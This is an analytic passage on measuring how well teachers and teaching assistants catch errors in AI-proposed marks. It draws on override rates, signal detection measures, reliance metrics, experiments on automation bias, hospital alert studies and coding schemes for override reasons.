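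In the economics course, the assistants corrected 11.3% of the AI system's judgements, and the expert's separate check put its error rate at 15.4%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a detection rate of at most 73%. This ceiling is rough because the two samples differ and the expert may have applied the rubric differently from the assistants. Lu and colleagues report 2,747 corrected judgements, but the average of 2.83 reversals per essay over 703 essays comes to about 1,990. The lower count would give an override rate of about 8% and a ceiling of about 53%.

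Researchers sometimes use the override rate to estimate the AI error rate. Lu and colleagues report that the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI system's judgements, and cite this as evidence that the system can score essays. They also cite the corrections as evidence that the assistants did not accept its suggestions blindly. But the 88.7% measures the system's accuracy only if the assistants caught every error and made no false overrides, which someone assessing their review would want to check. *PyEvalAI* has a similar problem, since its measure of AI accuracy relies on scores from tutors who were correcting the AI's output. If the tutors left some wrong scores in place, the AI system will look more accurate than it was.

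### No overrides at all

Suppose that a reviewer has checked 300 recommendations and changed none. Her observed rate is zero, but she might change one occasionally and not have done so yet. If her true override rate is *p* and each recommendation is independent of the others, the probability of no overrides in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

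*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, this gives 0.00994, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives a quick approximation. So the log supports the claim that she overrides fewer than about one recommendation in 100, if the 300 reviews are typical of her work.

The log doesn't show whether she would catch an error. If the AI system made no errors on those 300 scripts, a perfect reviewer would also have changed nothing. But if its error rate is 10%, about 30 of the recommendations were wrong and she left them all in place. The same formula with *n* = 30 then gives an upper limit of about 10% for her detection rate.

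The override rate is very uncertain when a teacher has reviewed only a few drafts. For example, a teacher who reviews 11 drafts and edits none could have a true editing rate as high as 24%. Some of the 57 teachers in Borchers and colleagues who never edited a draft may have seen too few to find one they wanted to change.

### CoGrader's rate of 64%

*CoGrader* reports that instructors adjusted or overrode an average of 64.09% of the AI system's scores and comments. The 12 participants were four professors or lecturers and eight senior PhD students who had been teaching assistants on the same master's course in data visualisation. Each graded five project reports from that course, with 50 minutes to learn the system and mark the reports.

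The 64.09% rate covers only the grading criteria that participants assigned to CoGrader's "Score Reference" mode, in which the AI system's result is a suggestion and the instructor makes the final judgement. Instructors can instead assign a criterion to "Auto Grade" mode and rely fully on the AI system's result. Participants assigned an average of 5.83 criteria to "Score Reference" and 4.50 to "Auto Grade", so the rate leaves out over two-fifths of the criteria, on which they had chosen to depend more on the AI system.

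CoGrader's developers conclude that instructors engaged with the AI output in a "deliberate and selective" way. The rate does show that these instructors did not approve everything in Score Reference mode. Other evidence suggests they were paying attention. They added an average of 5.25 comments of their own per report, and all of them said they reviewed nearly every AI comment before deciding what to do with it. Nine said they checked most of the facts the AI cited for the Auto Grade criteria against the student's report.

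"Selective" is a stronger claim, because it implies that participants changed the scores and comments that needed changing and left the others alone. The rate doesn't show whether they did, because it doesn't separate changes to good output from changes to bad output. It also combines scores with comments and rewording with reversal. The AI system's first attempts may also have needed a lot of work. Participants rated the reliability of its initial scores at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 6.08 after they had picked a strong and a weak report as benchmarks and asked it to grade again. Some of their changes may have been meant to steer this second round, since the system used the edited benchmark reports when it regraded the others.

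The developers had most of the data they needed to test whether participants' changes improved the AI system's scores. The course's instructor and two teaching assistants had already scored the five reports, and the participants' average scores came within five points of these original scores on every report. The largest gap was between a participant average of 84.1 and an original score of 79.3. But the study does not compare the AI system's own scores with the originals, so it does not show whether the participants' changes brought the scores closer to the originals on average.

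Participants also disagreed widely with one another, giving one report grades from C to A-minus. This could mean that they thought for themselves, but they had also chosen their own criteria, so the AI system may not have proposed the same scores to all of them. Results from 12 people who each marked five reports in a study would be hard to generalise to a lecturer with 200 reports and a deadline.

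### Override rates for medication alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

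The studies also assessed whether the overrides were appropriate, typically by having pharmacists or doctors check them against patients' charts, clinical guidelines and prescribers' recorded reasons. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied greatly with the type of alert. In a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode drug-allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

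Whether an override is appropriate can affect patients. An intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, also in the review, found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

Schools could adapt this check by having an independent expert re-mark every script whose mark a reviewer changed, which would be 60 scripts each for Reviewers A and B. The expert would find that all of A's changes and at most 10% of B's were justified, which is enough to tell the two reviewers apart. But the expert would not see the 40 errors that A missed, because A did not change those marks. Estimating the detection rate therefore requires checking unchanged marks as well.

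The hospital percentages should not become a benchmark for marking, because an alert appears only when the software suspects a problem, while an AI marking system proposes a mark for every script. Designers may also accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous prescription. If 90% of a hospital's alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who judges every one correctly will override 90% of them. A 90% override rate in marking would suggest that the AI system is nearly useless or that the reviewer applies a very different standard.

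Prescribing alerts and AI marks also differ in whether overriding is the easier option. The doctor has already decided what to prescribe when an alert interrupts her, so she overrides it by carrying on with her own plan. A reviewer who sees an AI mark before forming her own view has to choose a different mark to override it. Haste would therefore tend to raise the override rate for alerts and lower it for marks.

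### Admissions, placement and early warnings

Whether any school or university has published an override rate for an admissions, placement or early-warning system in regular use is unclear.

Software that warns of likely failure is more like a medication alert than an AI mark, because it flags only some cases. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 students and an adviser dismisses 30 of the flags. Her override rate is 30% as a share of flags, or 3% as a share of students. Neither figure covers struggling students the software missed, unless the adviser also reviews the other 900 and can add names.

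A college measuring overrides of placement recommendations would have to decide whether to count a student's own choice to take an easier course, or only an adviser's decision. Virginia Tech could publish how often its human and AI scores for application essays differ by more than two points, but that would be a disagreement rate. An override rate would require a record of what the AI model recommended, who saw the recommendation before deciding, and whether that person's decision differed from it.

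## Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Course staff can calculate a reviewer's detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations she corrects) and false override rate (the share of correct recommendations she wrongly changes) only if they know which recommendations were wrong. They can ask independent experts to re-mark a sample of scripts, or place known errors among the real recommendations.

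Reviewers A and B both had an override rate of 6%, but their detection and false override rates differ. Reviewer A has a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 0%, while Reviewer B, who changed marks at random, has a detection rate of at most 6% and a false override rate of 6%.

A course also needs enough wrong recommendations to measure a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer corrects 12 of 20, her detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. At an AI error rate of 10%, she would have to review about 200 ordinary scripts to encounter 20 errors.

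### Discrimination and readiness to override

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because she is better at recognising them, or because she is quicker to change any mark. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours on X-rays, separates these two explanations. In marking, the signal is a wrong recommendation, and an override is the reviewer's report that she has seen one. Two scores then describe her:

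discrimination: *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, and a higher *c* means she is more reluctant to override. Reviewer B's *d′* is at most zero, because she changes correct marks at least as often as she corrects wrong ones.

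Suppose two more reviewers, C and D, check the course in which 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| False override rate | 5% | 14.5% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 20 |
| Correct marks spoiled | 45 | About 130 |
| Wrong marks at the end | 85 | About 150 |

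Reviewer D catches more errors than Reviewer C because she overrides the AI system more readily, not because she is better at recognising them. Her overrides leave the course with more wrong marks than the 100 it would have had without her. If the AI system were wrong on half the scripts, D would do better than C, leaving about 173 wrong marks compared with 225. How readily a reviewer should override therefore depends on how often the AI system is wrong, which reviewers usually don't know.

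These scores are based on the assumption that the reviewer's impressions of wrong and correct recommendations follow normal curves of equal spread. They also can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as with Reviewer A, because *z* is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count and one to each total, which gives Reviewer A a *d′* of about 3.5. If a course includes only a few wrong recommendations, it would be better to report the two rates and the counts used to calculate them.

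### Weight of advice

If the reviewer saves her own mark before she sees the recommendation, the log also shows how far the recommendation moved her. The earlier model of her final mark, *D* = *m* + *a*(*r* − *m*), can be rearranged to give the weight *a*, which researchers call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final mark − first mark) / (recommendation − first mark)

For the anchored 6 on script 412, this gives (6 − 5)/(7 − 5), or 0.5, as before. The ratio is undefined when the first mark equals the recommendation. When they are one mark apart, a reviewer who uses whole marks can score only 0 or 1 unless she moves away from the recommendation or past it.

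If experts had settled on 7 for script 412 instead of 5, the weight of advice would still be 0.5, but the AI system would have moved her towards the right mark instead of away from it. The average weight therefore shows only how much the recommendations influenced reviewers, and someone still has to check whether that influence was good.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that take correctness into account. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which the person switched to the right answer when her first judgement was wrong and the AI system was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which she kept her answer when her first judgement was right and the AI system was wrong.

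Suppose a teaching assistant judges whether essays meet a rubric item, yes or no, and then sees the AI system's judgement. They disagree on 60 essays:

| First judgement | AI system | What she does | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | 9 |

RAIR = 28/40 = 0.70

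RSR = 11/20 = 0.55

The reviewer switched to the AI's recommendation in 70% of the cases where she should have and 45% of those where she shouldn't have. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would switch equally often in both, so RAIR and RSR would add up to about 1. Hers add up to 1.25, which suggests she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. But the 95% interval for the 25-point difference runs from about −1 to 51 points, so 60 cases aren't quite enough to rule out luck.

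She ended with 39 right answers out of 60. She would have had 20 if she had kept every first judgement and 40 if she had accepted every recommendation, so her own reasoning on these essays did not help the students more than accepting them all would have.

RSR can be much higher than the detection rate. Suppose the assistant and the AI system made the same mistake on 30 further essays. Because they agreed, nothing prompted her to look again, and all 30 errors stood. Her RSR stays at 0.55 because it measures how well she resists bad advice when her first judgement was right, which excludes these essays. Her detection rate is 11 out of 50, or 22%, because it measures how well she protects students from all the AI system's errors, including those she would have made herself.

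Applying RAIR and RSR to marks requires some extra decisions, such as how far a mark can be off and still count as correct. On script 412, with a tolerance of one mark, a reviewer who starts at 5 and ends at 6 still has a correct mark, so RSR counts her as having resisted the wrong recommendation. The weight of advice shows that she moved halfway towards it.

Separating the two measures can reveal effects that an overall accuracy figure would hide. According to Casolin and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting the features behind a recommendation helped people accept good advice (RAIR) but made no significant difference to whether they rejected bad advice (RSR). In their own experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from any style of explanation, and the styles that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong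 recommendations. Showing a justification beside each mark in a marking system may therefore leave the detection rate unchanged or lower it.

### How recording a first judgement changes the review

RAIR, RSR and the weight of advice all depend on the reviewer's own first judgement, which the propose-and-confirm workflow does not log. Most researchers therefore ask for a judgement before they show the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design.

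But asking for the first judgement changes what the researchers are measuring. A reviewer who must save a mark first, and takes that step seriously, can't approve the script unread. Once she has saved a 5, she may also be reluctant to change it, which would raise her RSR and lower her RAIR. A compulsory first mark is arguably a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice, which Raees and Papangelis list among the methods that improved reliance.

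If a department tests its reviewers with a first mark and then drops that step to save time, it can't assume that the results still hold. It could instead show the recommendation on a random selection of scripts, hide it on the rest, and compare how many final marks are wrong where the AI system was wrong. Reviewers would work as they normally do in both groups. The comparison gives the average effect of the recommendations, but not a separate RAIR for each reviewer.

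### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

The largest experiment on teachers reviewing wrong marks used random assignment, but every group received a recommendation. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) surveyed 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject area, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed which were correct.

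For about half the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed 5 was too harsh. For the others, one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Teachers were also randomly assigned to read that either a human colleague or an AI grading system had proposed the 5. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

Goulas and colleagues' main outcome was the "grading fairness gap", which is how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of three marks.

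| Proposed mark of 5 | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | 0.003 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) | 0.685 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI system ended up further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by 1.384. The adjustment accounts for teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.200, or about 14%. The result held in several checks, including one that allowed the fair mark to vary by a point.

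Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the labels when the mark was lenient. The label may still have made a difference, because the interval is wide enough to include an effect of 0.3 marks in either direction. However, they report that in a model combining both cases, the AI label had a significantly larger effect when the mark was harsh.

The gap under the human label matters at least as much as the difference between labels. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark ended an average of 1.384 marks from the fair one, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. In the lenient case the average was 1.930, nearly two-thirds of the way from the fair mark to the proposed 5. If the AI label adds 0.3 marks to a gap of 1.4, hiding the label would leave most of the gap.

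It is reasonable to call the extra 0.3 marks automation bias, because only the supposed source of the mark differed. Attributing the gap under the human label to anchoring would require a comparison with teachers who marked the same exercise with no 5 beside it. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) had no such group because it was registered as a comparison of human and AI first graders. The gap may also reflect teachers who did not treat the list as a formula worth two marks per part. Others may dislike giving anyone a 2, which would widen the gap in the lenient case whatever mark they had seen first. In written comments, some teachers mentioned illness or family circumstances as reasons to depart from a purely technical mark.

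The article doesn't give a detection rate either. An extra gap of 0.3 marks could mean that ten more teachers in every hundred left the 5 alone instead of entering an 8, or that nearly every teacher changed the mark by slightly less. The difference matters to a student whose mark goes unchanged. Goulas and colleagues have deposited their anonymised data, so other researchers could count how many teachers came within one mark of the fair one. They couldn't calculate a false override rate, however, because every proposed mark in the experiment was wrong, so a teacher who distrusts all proposed marks would have looked like a careful reviewer.

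The AI label had a statistically significant effect in the harsh case among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It had no significant effect among older teachers, those with less formal education, science teachers or those less confident in their technological skills. The article's summary presents this as a blind spot among likely early adopters of AI. The results section qualifies this claim, since some of the confidence intervals overlap and an effect that is significant in only one group may still be the same size in both.

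### Did teachers defer because they thought the AI system was able?

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the proposed mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain why the AI label mattered. Their method, mediation analysis, splits the effect of the label into a part that passes through a rating and a part that does not. The part passing through ability is a product:

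indirect effect = (change in the ability rating caused by the AI label) × (change in the gap for each extra point of ability)

In the harsh case, this product was 0.218, or 73% of the 0.300-mark difference. Goulas and colleagues conclude that the AI label made teachers think the grader was more able, and that teachers deferred more to a grader they considered able.

Yet the same article reports that teachers rated human graders higher on ability than AI graders in both the harsh and lenient cases. If so, the first number in the product is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought more highly of the grader ended closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of the explanation offered.

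Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI grader's disadvantage on ability was smaller in the harsh case than in the lenient one, and suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. But the AI grader was still at a disadvantage in the harsh case, and the analysis of that case compares the two labels only within it. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics could in principle reverse the sign, though the article's text doesn't mention this. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the finding that teachers corrected harsh marks less under an AI label is much better supported than the reason given for it.

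The order of the questions is also a problem. A teacher who has just left a 5 in place may rate the grader as capable because she agreed with it. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are only suggestive evidence about causes.

The experiment has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Each teacher judged one exercise, and the survey took a median of about seven minutes. No student received any of the marks. The list of correct answers removed the hard part of marking, which is working out what the student got right. In a real course, ambiguity and fatigue might make reviewers rely more on the AI system, or real consequences might make them check more carefully. Every error was three marks, so the experiment can't show whether teachers would notice a one-mark error or an incorrect mark of 9.

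The same three researchers have registered an experiment that includes the missing group. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), teachers see no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short explanation. The plan was to recruit 1,500 teachers. Some of the AI marks are correct and others are wrong, so the experiment could measure a detection rate and a false override rate as well as the average effect of seeing a recommendation. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), another registered experiment, compares teachers who mark without AI, with AI but no training, and with both AI guidance and training. Neither experiment appears to have public results yet.

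### When accepting the recommendation is the better choice

A high acceptance rate is a bad sign only if the reviewer is accepting errors. Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, studied a task on which the AI system seemed much better than the teachers. Professors in Brazil classified medical exam questions by the kind of thinking each requires, using Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The AI's recommendations were about the questions, not students' answers.

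The AI system, an adapted version of ChatGPT, matched the expert standard on 95 of 100 new questions. The two professors in the article's detailed table initially matched it on 45% and 63% of their questions. If those figures are a fair guide, a professor who accepted every recommendation would match the expert far more often. The professors followed the AI system 75.2% of the time, and Lopes and colleagues say that the professors' accuracy rose, but the article doesn't give their final accuracy.

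The article also reports that professors who rejected the AI system's advice were right only 29.4% of the time, and attributes this to overconfidence. That percentage matches 5 cases out of 17, all from one professor. The table includes only questions on which a professor initially disagreed with the expert, so it omits any question that she first classified correctly and then kept her answer to despite a wrong recommendation. This makes overriding look worse than it was. It is also unclear how five of the 17 answers could count as correct when all 17 began as disagreements with the expert standard.

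On these figures, the RAIR of the professor with the 17 cases is at most 0.29, even if the AI system was right every time she switched to its answer. The other professor's is at most 0.67, based on only six cases. Both kept some wrong answers after seeing a right one, whereas people usually worry about reviewers accepting the AI system's wrong answers. The article doesn't give the counts needed to calculate an RSR.

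Reviewers had few wrong recommendations to catch. With an error rate of 5%, the AI system would give two or three wrong recommendations on the 50 questions in this part of the study. It may have given fewer, because these questions came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop it.

The AI system's errors were also concentrated in one place. In the test on 100 new questions, it put all four "Analyze" questions into the "Understand" category. A professor who accepted every answer would do well on average but get every "Analyze" question wrong. She would need to override only those few answers, and a single acceptance rate can't show whether she did. Lopes and colleagues had the professors classify some questions before seeing the AI system's answer and others after seeing it. The article does not report separate results for the two orders, which would have helped show how recording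 a first judgement changes a review.

### Warnings about AI errors

A department could easily tell reviewers that the AI system makes mistakes, and might hope that they would then catch more of them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments, the first with university students and the other two with people recruited online. None of the experiments was about teachers. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. In the first phase, a simulated AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours.

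Each answer was either positive or negative, so an error on one of those ten samples means that the participant agreed with the wrong advice. In the first experiment, participants who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of these samples, which is a detection rate of 87%. The detection rate was 80% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 71% for those who had read neither. The false override rate was only about 1% to 2% in each group, so the warned participants were not simply rejecting everything. But the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence for stressing errors over accuracy.

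A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated it and added a group that worked without AI advice:

| Share of errors on samples where the AI advice was wrong | AI on | AI switched off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice in either phase | 4% | 6% |

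This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI system was on. Both groups with advice did far worse on these samples than people working alone, who were right 96% of the time. The Greek experiment lacks this comparison, which here leaves little doubt that the recommendations caused most of the errors. The advice helped on one other type of sample, where the AI system was right and people working alone had an error rate of 13%. Across all 60 samples, though, the groups with advice had an error rate of about 6%, twice that of the group without it.

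Vicente and Matute were mainly interested in what happened after the AI system was switched off. Unwarned participants kept making the system's characteristic error significantly more often than the unassisted group, while warned participants did not differ significantly from that group. But the warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning prevented this carry-over is only suggestive.

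If something similar happens in marking, it affects the measures that depend on a first judgement. A reviewer who has spent a term looking at an AI system's marks may start to favour long answers if the system does. Her first mark, saved before she sees the recommendation, would then already be closer to it. She would agree with the system more often, and her RSR would not count the resulting errors. A department could check for this by having her mark some of the same scripts blind at the start and end of the term, or by comparing her marks with those of colleagues who had never used the system.

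The tissue task was far simpler than marking an essay. Participants could see the right answer by comparing two colours, they had no professional duty to anyone, and the AI system repeated one mistake. The experiments show that people can follow wrong advice and make errors they would easily have avoided alone, but not how often a chemistry teacher would do so.

### From novices to educators

Most research on reliance is limited by its use of novices. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, seven of which concerned education or learning. Twenty of the 22 used novices, often recruited through online platforms, and in nearly half, the task had little to do with the participants' expertise. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, so sample size was not usually the problem.

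There is reason to expect educators to do better than these novices. Raees and Papangelis note that people tend to lean on AI advice more when they lack expertise, particularly as tasks become harder. A teacher who has marked the same topic for 20 years can compare the recommendation with her own standard. But the Greek teachers averaged about 20 years' experience and still ended well away from the fair mark on an easy exercise. The medical professors also had long teaching experience, and one of them rejected good advice more often than she took it. These results don't provide a single correction for estimating teachers' detection rates from those of novices.

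The measures apply to other settings better than the percentages do. A university can calculate detection, false override, RAIR and RSR for its own reviewers and scripts if it has reference marks. RAIR and RSR also require the judgements reviewers made before seeing the AI's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had mostly used such measures for one-off choices with a fixed right answer. Yes-or-no rubric items fit that description well, but placement decisions fit it only if someone can establish the right level for the student.

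A detection rate hardly applies to AI-drafted feedback, because a teacher can keep half of a suggested comment, and two quite different comments on the same essay can both be good. To calculate one, educators would first have to agree on what counts as an error in a comment, such as praise for an argument the student never made, and then count how often reviewers remove such errors.

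## Recorded reasons for overrides

Course staff who have no reference marks can still ask a reviewer why she changed a mark. If she lowers script 412 from 7 to 5, she might write, "Says that prices rose but doesn't explain why, as the rubric requires." Anyone with the script and the rubric can check this reason, but they couldn't check "Seemed too high." A usable reason connects the override to something relevant in the student's work, which a count of overrides can't do.

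Reasons can also explain decisions that look arbitrary in a log. In the computer graphics exam that AlGhamdi studied, one question asked what information the shades of grey in an image give the software about a material. On two scripts, the lecturer first gave 0 and the AI system gave 0.5. After a second look, the lecturer kept the 0 on one script and raised the other to 0.5. According to the lecturer's notes, one student had only used the right vocabulary, while the other had linked black to one extreme of the material's property. Another expert could read both answers and decide whether that difference is worth half a mark.

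### Free text, a fixed list or both

| Format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The details of the case, including causes that nobody expected | Easy counting, because someone has to read and sort every entry |
| Fixed list | Quick answers that staff can count | The part of the work that mattered, and any reason not on the list |
| List with free text | A count, plus details when the reviewer adds them | Most of the details, if reviewers can skip the text |

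Hospital software often asks doctors for a reason when they override an alert, so hospital records show how these formats work in practice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 661 cases they chose one of four specific reasons: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. All four describe what the doctor would do next, so doctors could not use them to object to the recommendation. In the 98 free-text comments, some doctors disagreed with the alert and others left the decision to another physician.

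A list of override reasons for marking would have the same fault if its options were "will check at moderation" and "will discuss with student". A reviewer who thought the AI system had misread the answer would have to choose a different reason or type in their own.

### How stock answers arise

Poly and colleagues found that the two most common reasons for overriding medication alerts were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. They point out that nothing confirmed that the doctors had monitored their patients.

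Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked patients' records against the reasons prescribers gave for overriding drug-interaction alerts. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates at a group of American primary care practices. The software required prescribers to choose a reason from a list, and they chose "will monitor as recommended" 218 times. The researchers judged 121 of those overrides appropriate, searched the patients' records for the monitoring, and found it in 43 cases.

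The same prescribers chose "other" 98 times and left the text box empty 80 of those times. In 70 of those 80 cases, the patient's notes contained a possible reason, most often that the patient had previously had both drugs together. A blank box therefore doesn't show that the prescriber had no reason.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found even less information in the records of two Saudi hospitals. Of 4.2 million overrides, 43% carried the reason "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Another 38% had no reason selected. Doctors typed something for about one override in 300, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

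The number of alerts was probably a major cause of this, because the software produced more than three for every inpatient drug order. A doctor facing that many will tend to pick whatever clears the screen. Two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides still judged about 80% appropriate, but they had deliberately included rare types of alert, so the sample doesn't represent all 4.2 million.

A reviewer with 1,000 scripts and 72 seconds for each is under similar pressure. Course staff can at least remove options that only restate the override, such as "academic judgement" or "adjusted after review". If one option still accounts for most of the overrides, they should compare that reason with the scripts for a few of them.

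### A coding scheme for marking

To count free-text reasons, staff have to code them, which means sorting them into categories. Six categories cover most overrides of a mark.

| Code | Example of a reviewer's reason | What the coder checks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misread the work | "It read the student's 1.7 as 17." | The script |
| The AI misapplied the rubric | "It took off a mark for spelling, which the rubric ignores." | The rubric and the AI's justification |
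| The rubric is unclear | "The rubric wants a 'labelled graph', and only one axis has a label." | Whether the rubric settles the point |
| The reviewer knows something about the student | "He has an approved adjustment for dyslexia." | A record outside the script |
| The reviewer prefers a different standard | "I never give full marks for bullet points, even though the rubric allows them." | Whether the rubric allows what she penalised |
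| No usable reason | "Changed after review." | Whether the reason mentions anything specific |

A reviewer who disagrees with the AI system's mark will usually blame the system, regardless of the rubric, so the coder should check the rubric. If it clearly supports the reviewer's mark, the AI system misapplied it. If it clearly supports the AI system's mark, the reviewer prefers a different standard. If a careful reader could defend either mark, the rubric is unclear.

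Each code calls for a different response. If the AI system often misreads handwritten diagrams, a course might stop sending them to it. An unclear rubric needs rewriting before anyone marks the next batch. A reviewer who prefers her own standard is using her own reasons, but her students may be marked differently from those of a colleague who follows the rubric.

Coders should also record whether the reason is true. For example, a reviewer may write that the AI system misread 1.7 as 17, even though the student did write 17. The coder codes the claim as the reviewer made it and marks in a separate yes-or-no column whether the student's script supports it.

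Drafted feedback needs at least one more code, for comments that are correct but unhelpful. The teaching assistants interviewed by Lu and colleagues sometimes replaced several AI comments on separate rubric items with a single broader one, for instance when a student had confused "demand" with "quantity demanded", to draw the student's attention to the missing concept instead of the details. Counting the discarded comments as AI errors would misrepresent why the assistants discarded them.

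### When two coders disagree

Suppose the reviewer lowers the score for script 412 from 7 to 5 and writes, "Mentions inflation but doesn't explain it." Two coders classify this reason separately. One decides that the AI system misapplied the rubric, and the other decides that the rubric is unclear.

They then look at the rubric together. If the marks are for "explains the effect of inflation", a mere mention doesn't qualify, so they agree that the rubric was misapplied. If the marks are for "discusses inflation", a careful reader could accept a brief mention, so they agree that the rubric is unclear. They add the example to their written instructions so that they treat similar cases the same way. If they still can't agree, a third person who knows the subject decides.

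Alsaidan and colleagues used this procedure to judge overrides. A practising pharmacist was available as the third assessor, but the first two never needed one in the pilot. Slight and colleagues saved time by having a pharmacist review all 338 overrides that had passed an initial screening while a physician independently reviewed 80 of them. A course could likewise have one coder classify every reason and a second independently classify a sample. It should keep the coders' answers from before they discuss and resolve disagreements, because these are needed to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance.

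### Nineteen adjustments in one exam

AlGhamdi offers a rare published log of reasons from real marking. The lecturer had marked 35 exams before seeing any marks from Claude Code, an AI coding tool made by Anthropic. The lecturer then compared the two sets of marks on all 35 and wrote a reason for each of 19 decisions, all of which concern the 20 exams used to measure agreement:

| Decision | Recorded cause | Cases |
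|---|---|---|
| AI mark overridden | AI gave credit for keywords without an explanation | 5 |
| AI mark overridden | AI took a crossed-out option as the student's choice | 1 |
| AI mark overridden | AI misread a correct drawing | 1 |
| Human mark raised to match the AI's | Written answer deserved more credit | 6 |
| Human mark raised to match the AI's | Drawing had the right points, joined in the wrong order | 2 |
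| Human mark revised independently | Student drew the right shape in the wrong plane | 3 |
| Human mark kept | AI gave full marks to a drawing with an extra line | 1 |

In the six-code scheme, the five keyword cases are misapplied rubrics, because the marking scheme required understanding and the AI system gave marks for vocabulary. The crossed-out option and the correct drawing are misreadings. The drawing with the extra line could be coded either way, because the AI system may have missed the line or may have seen it and not treated it as an error. Only the system's written justification could help a coder choose, and even that might not reflect how it arrived at the mark.

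Of the 19 decisions, 11 changed the human mark and 7 changed the AI's. On eight answers, the lecturer concluded that the AI system had been right. Treating every disagreement as an AI error would have misclassified those eight. The six codes describe why a reviewer departs from a recommendation, so they don't cover these cases. A course in which reviewers mark first therefore needs another code for "my first mark was wrong".

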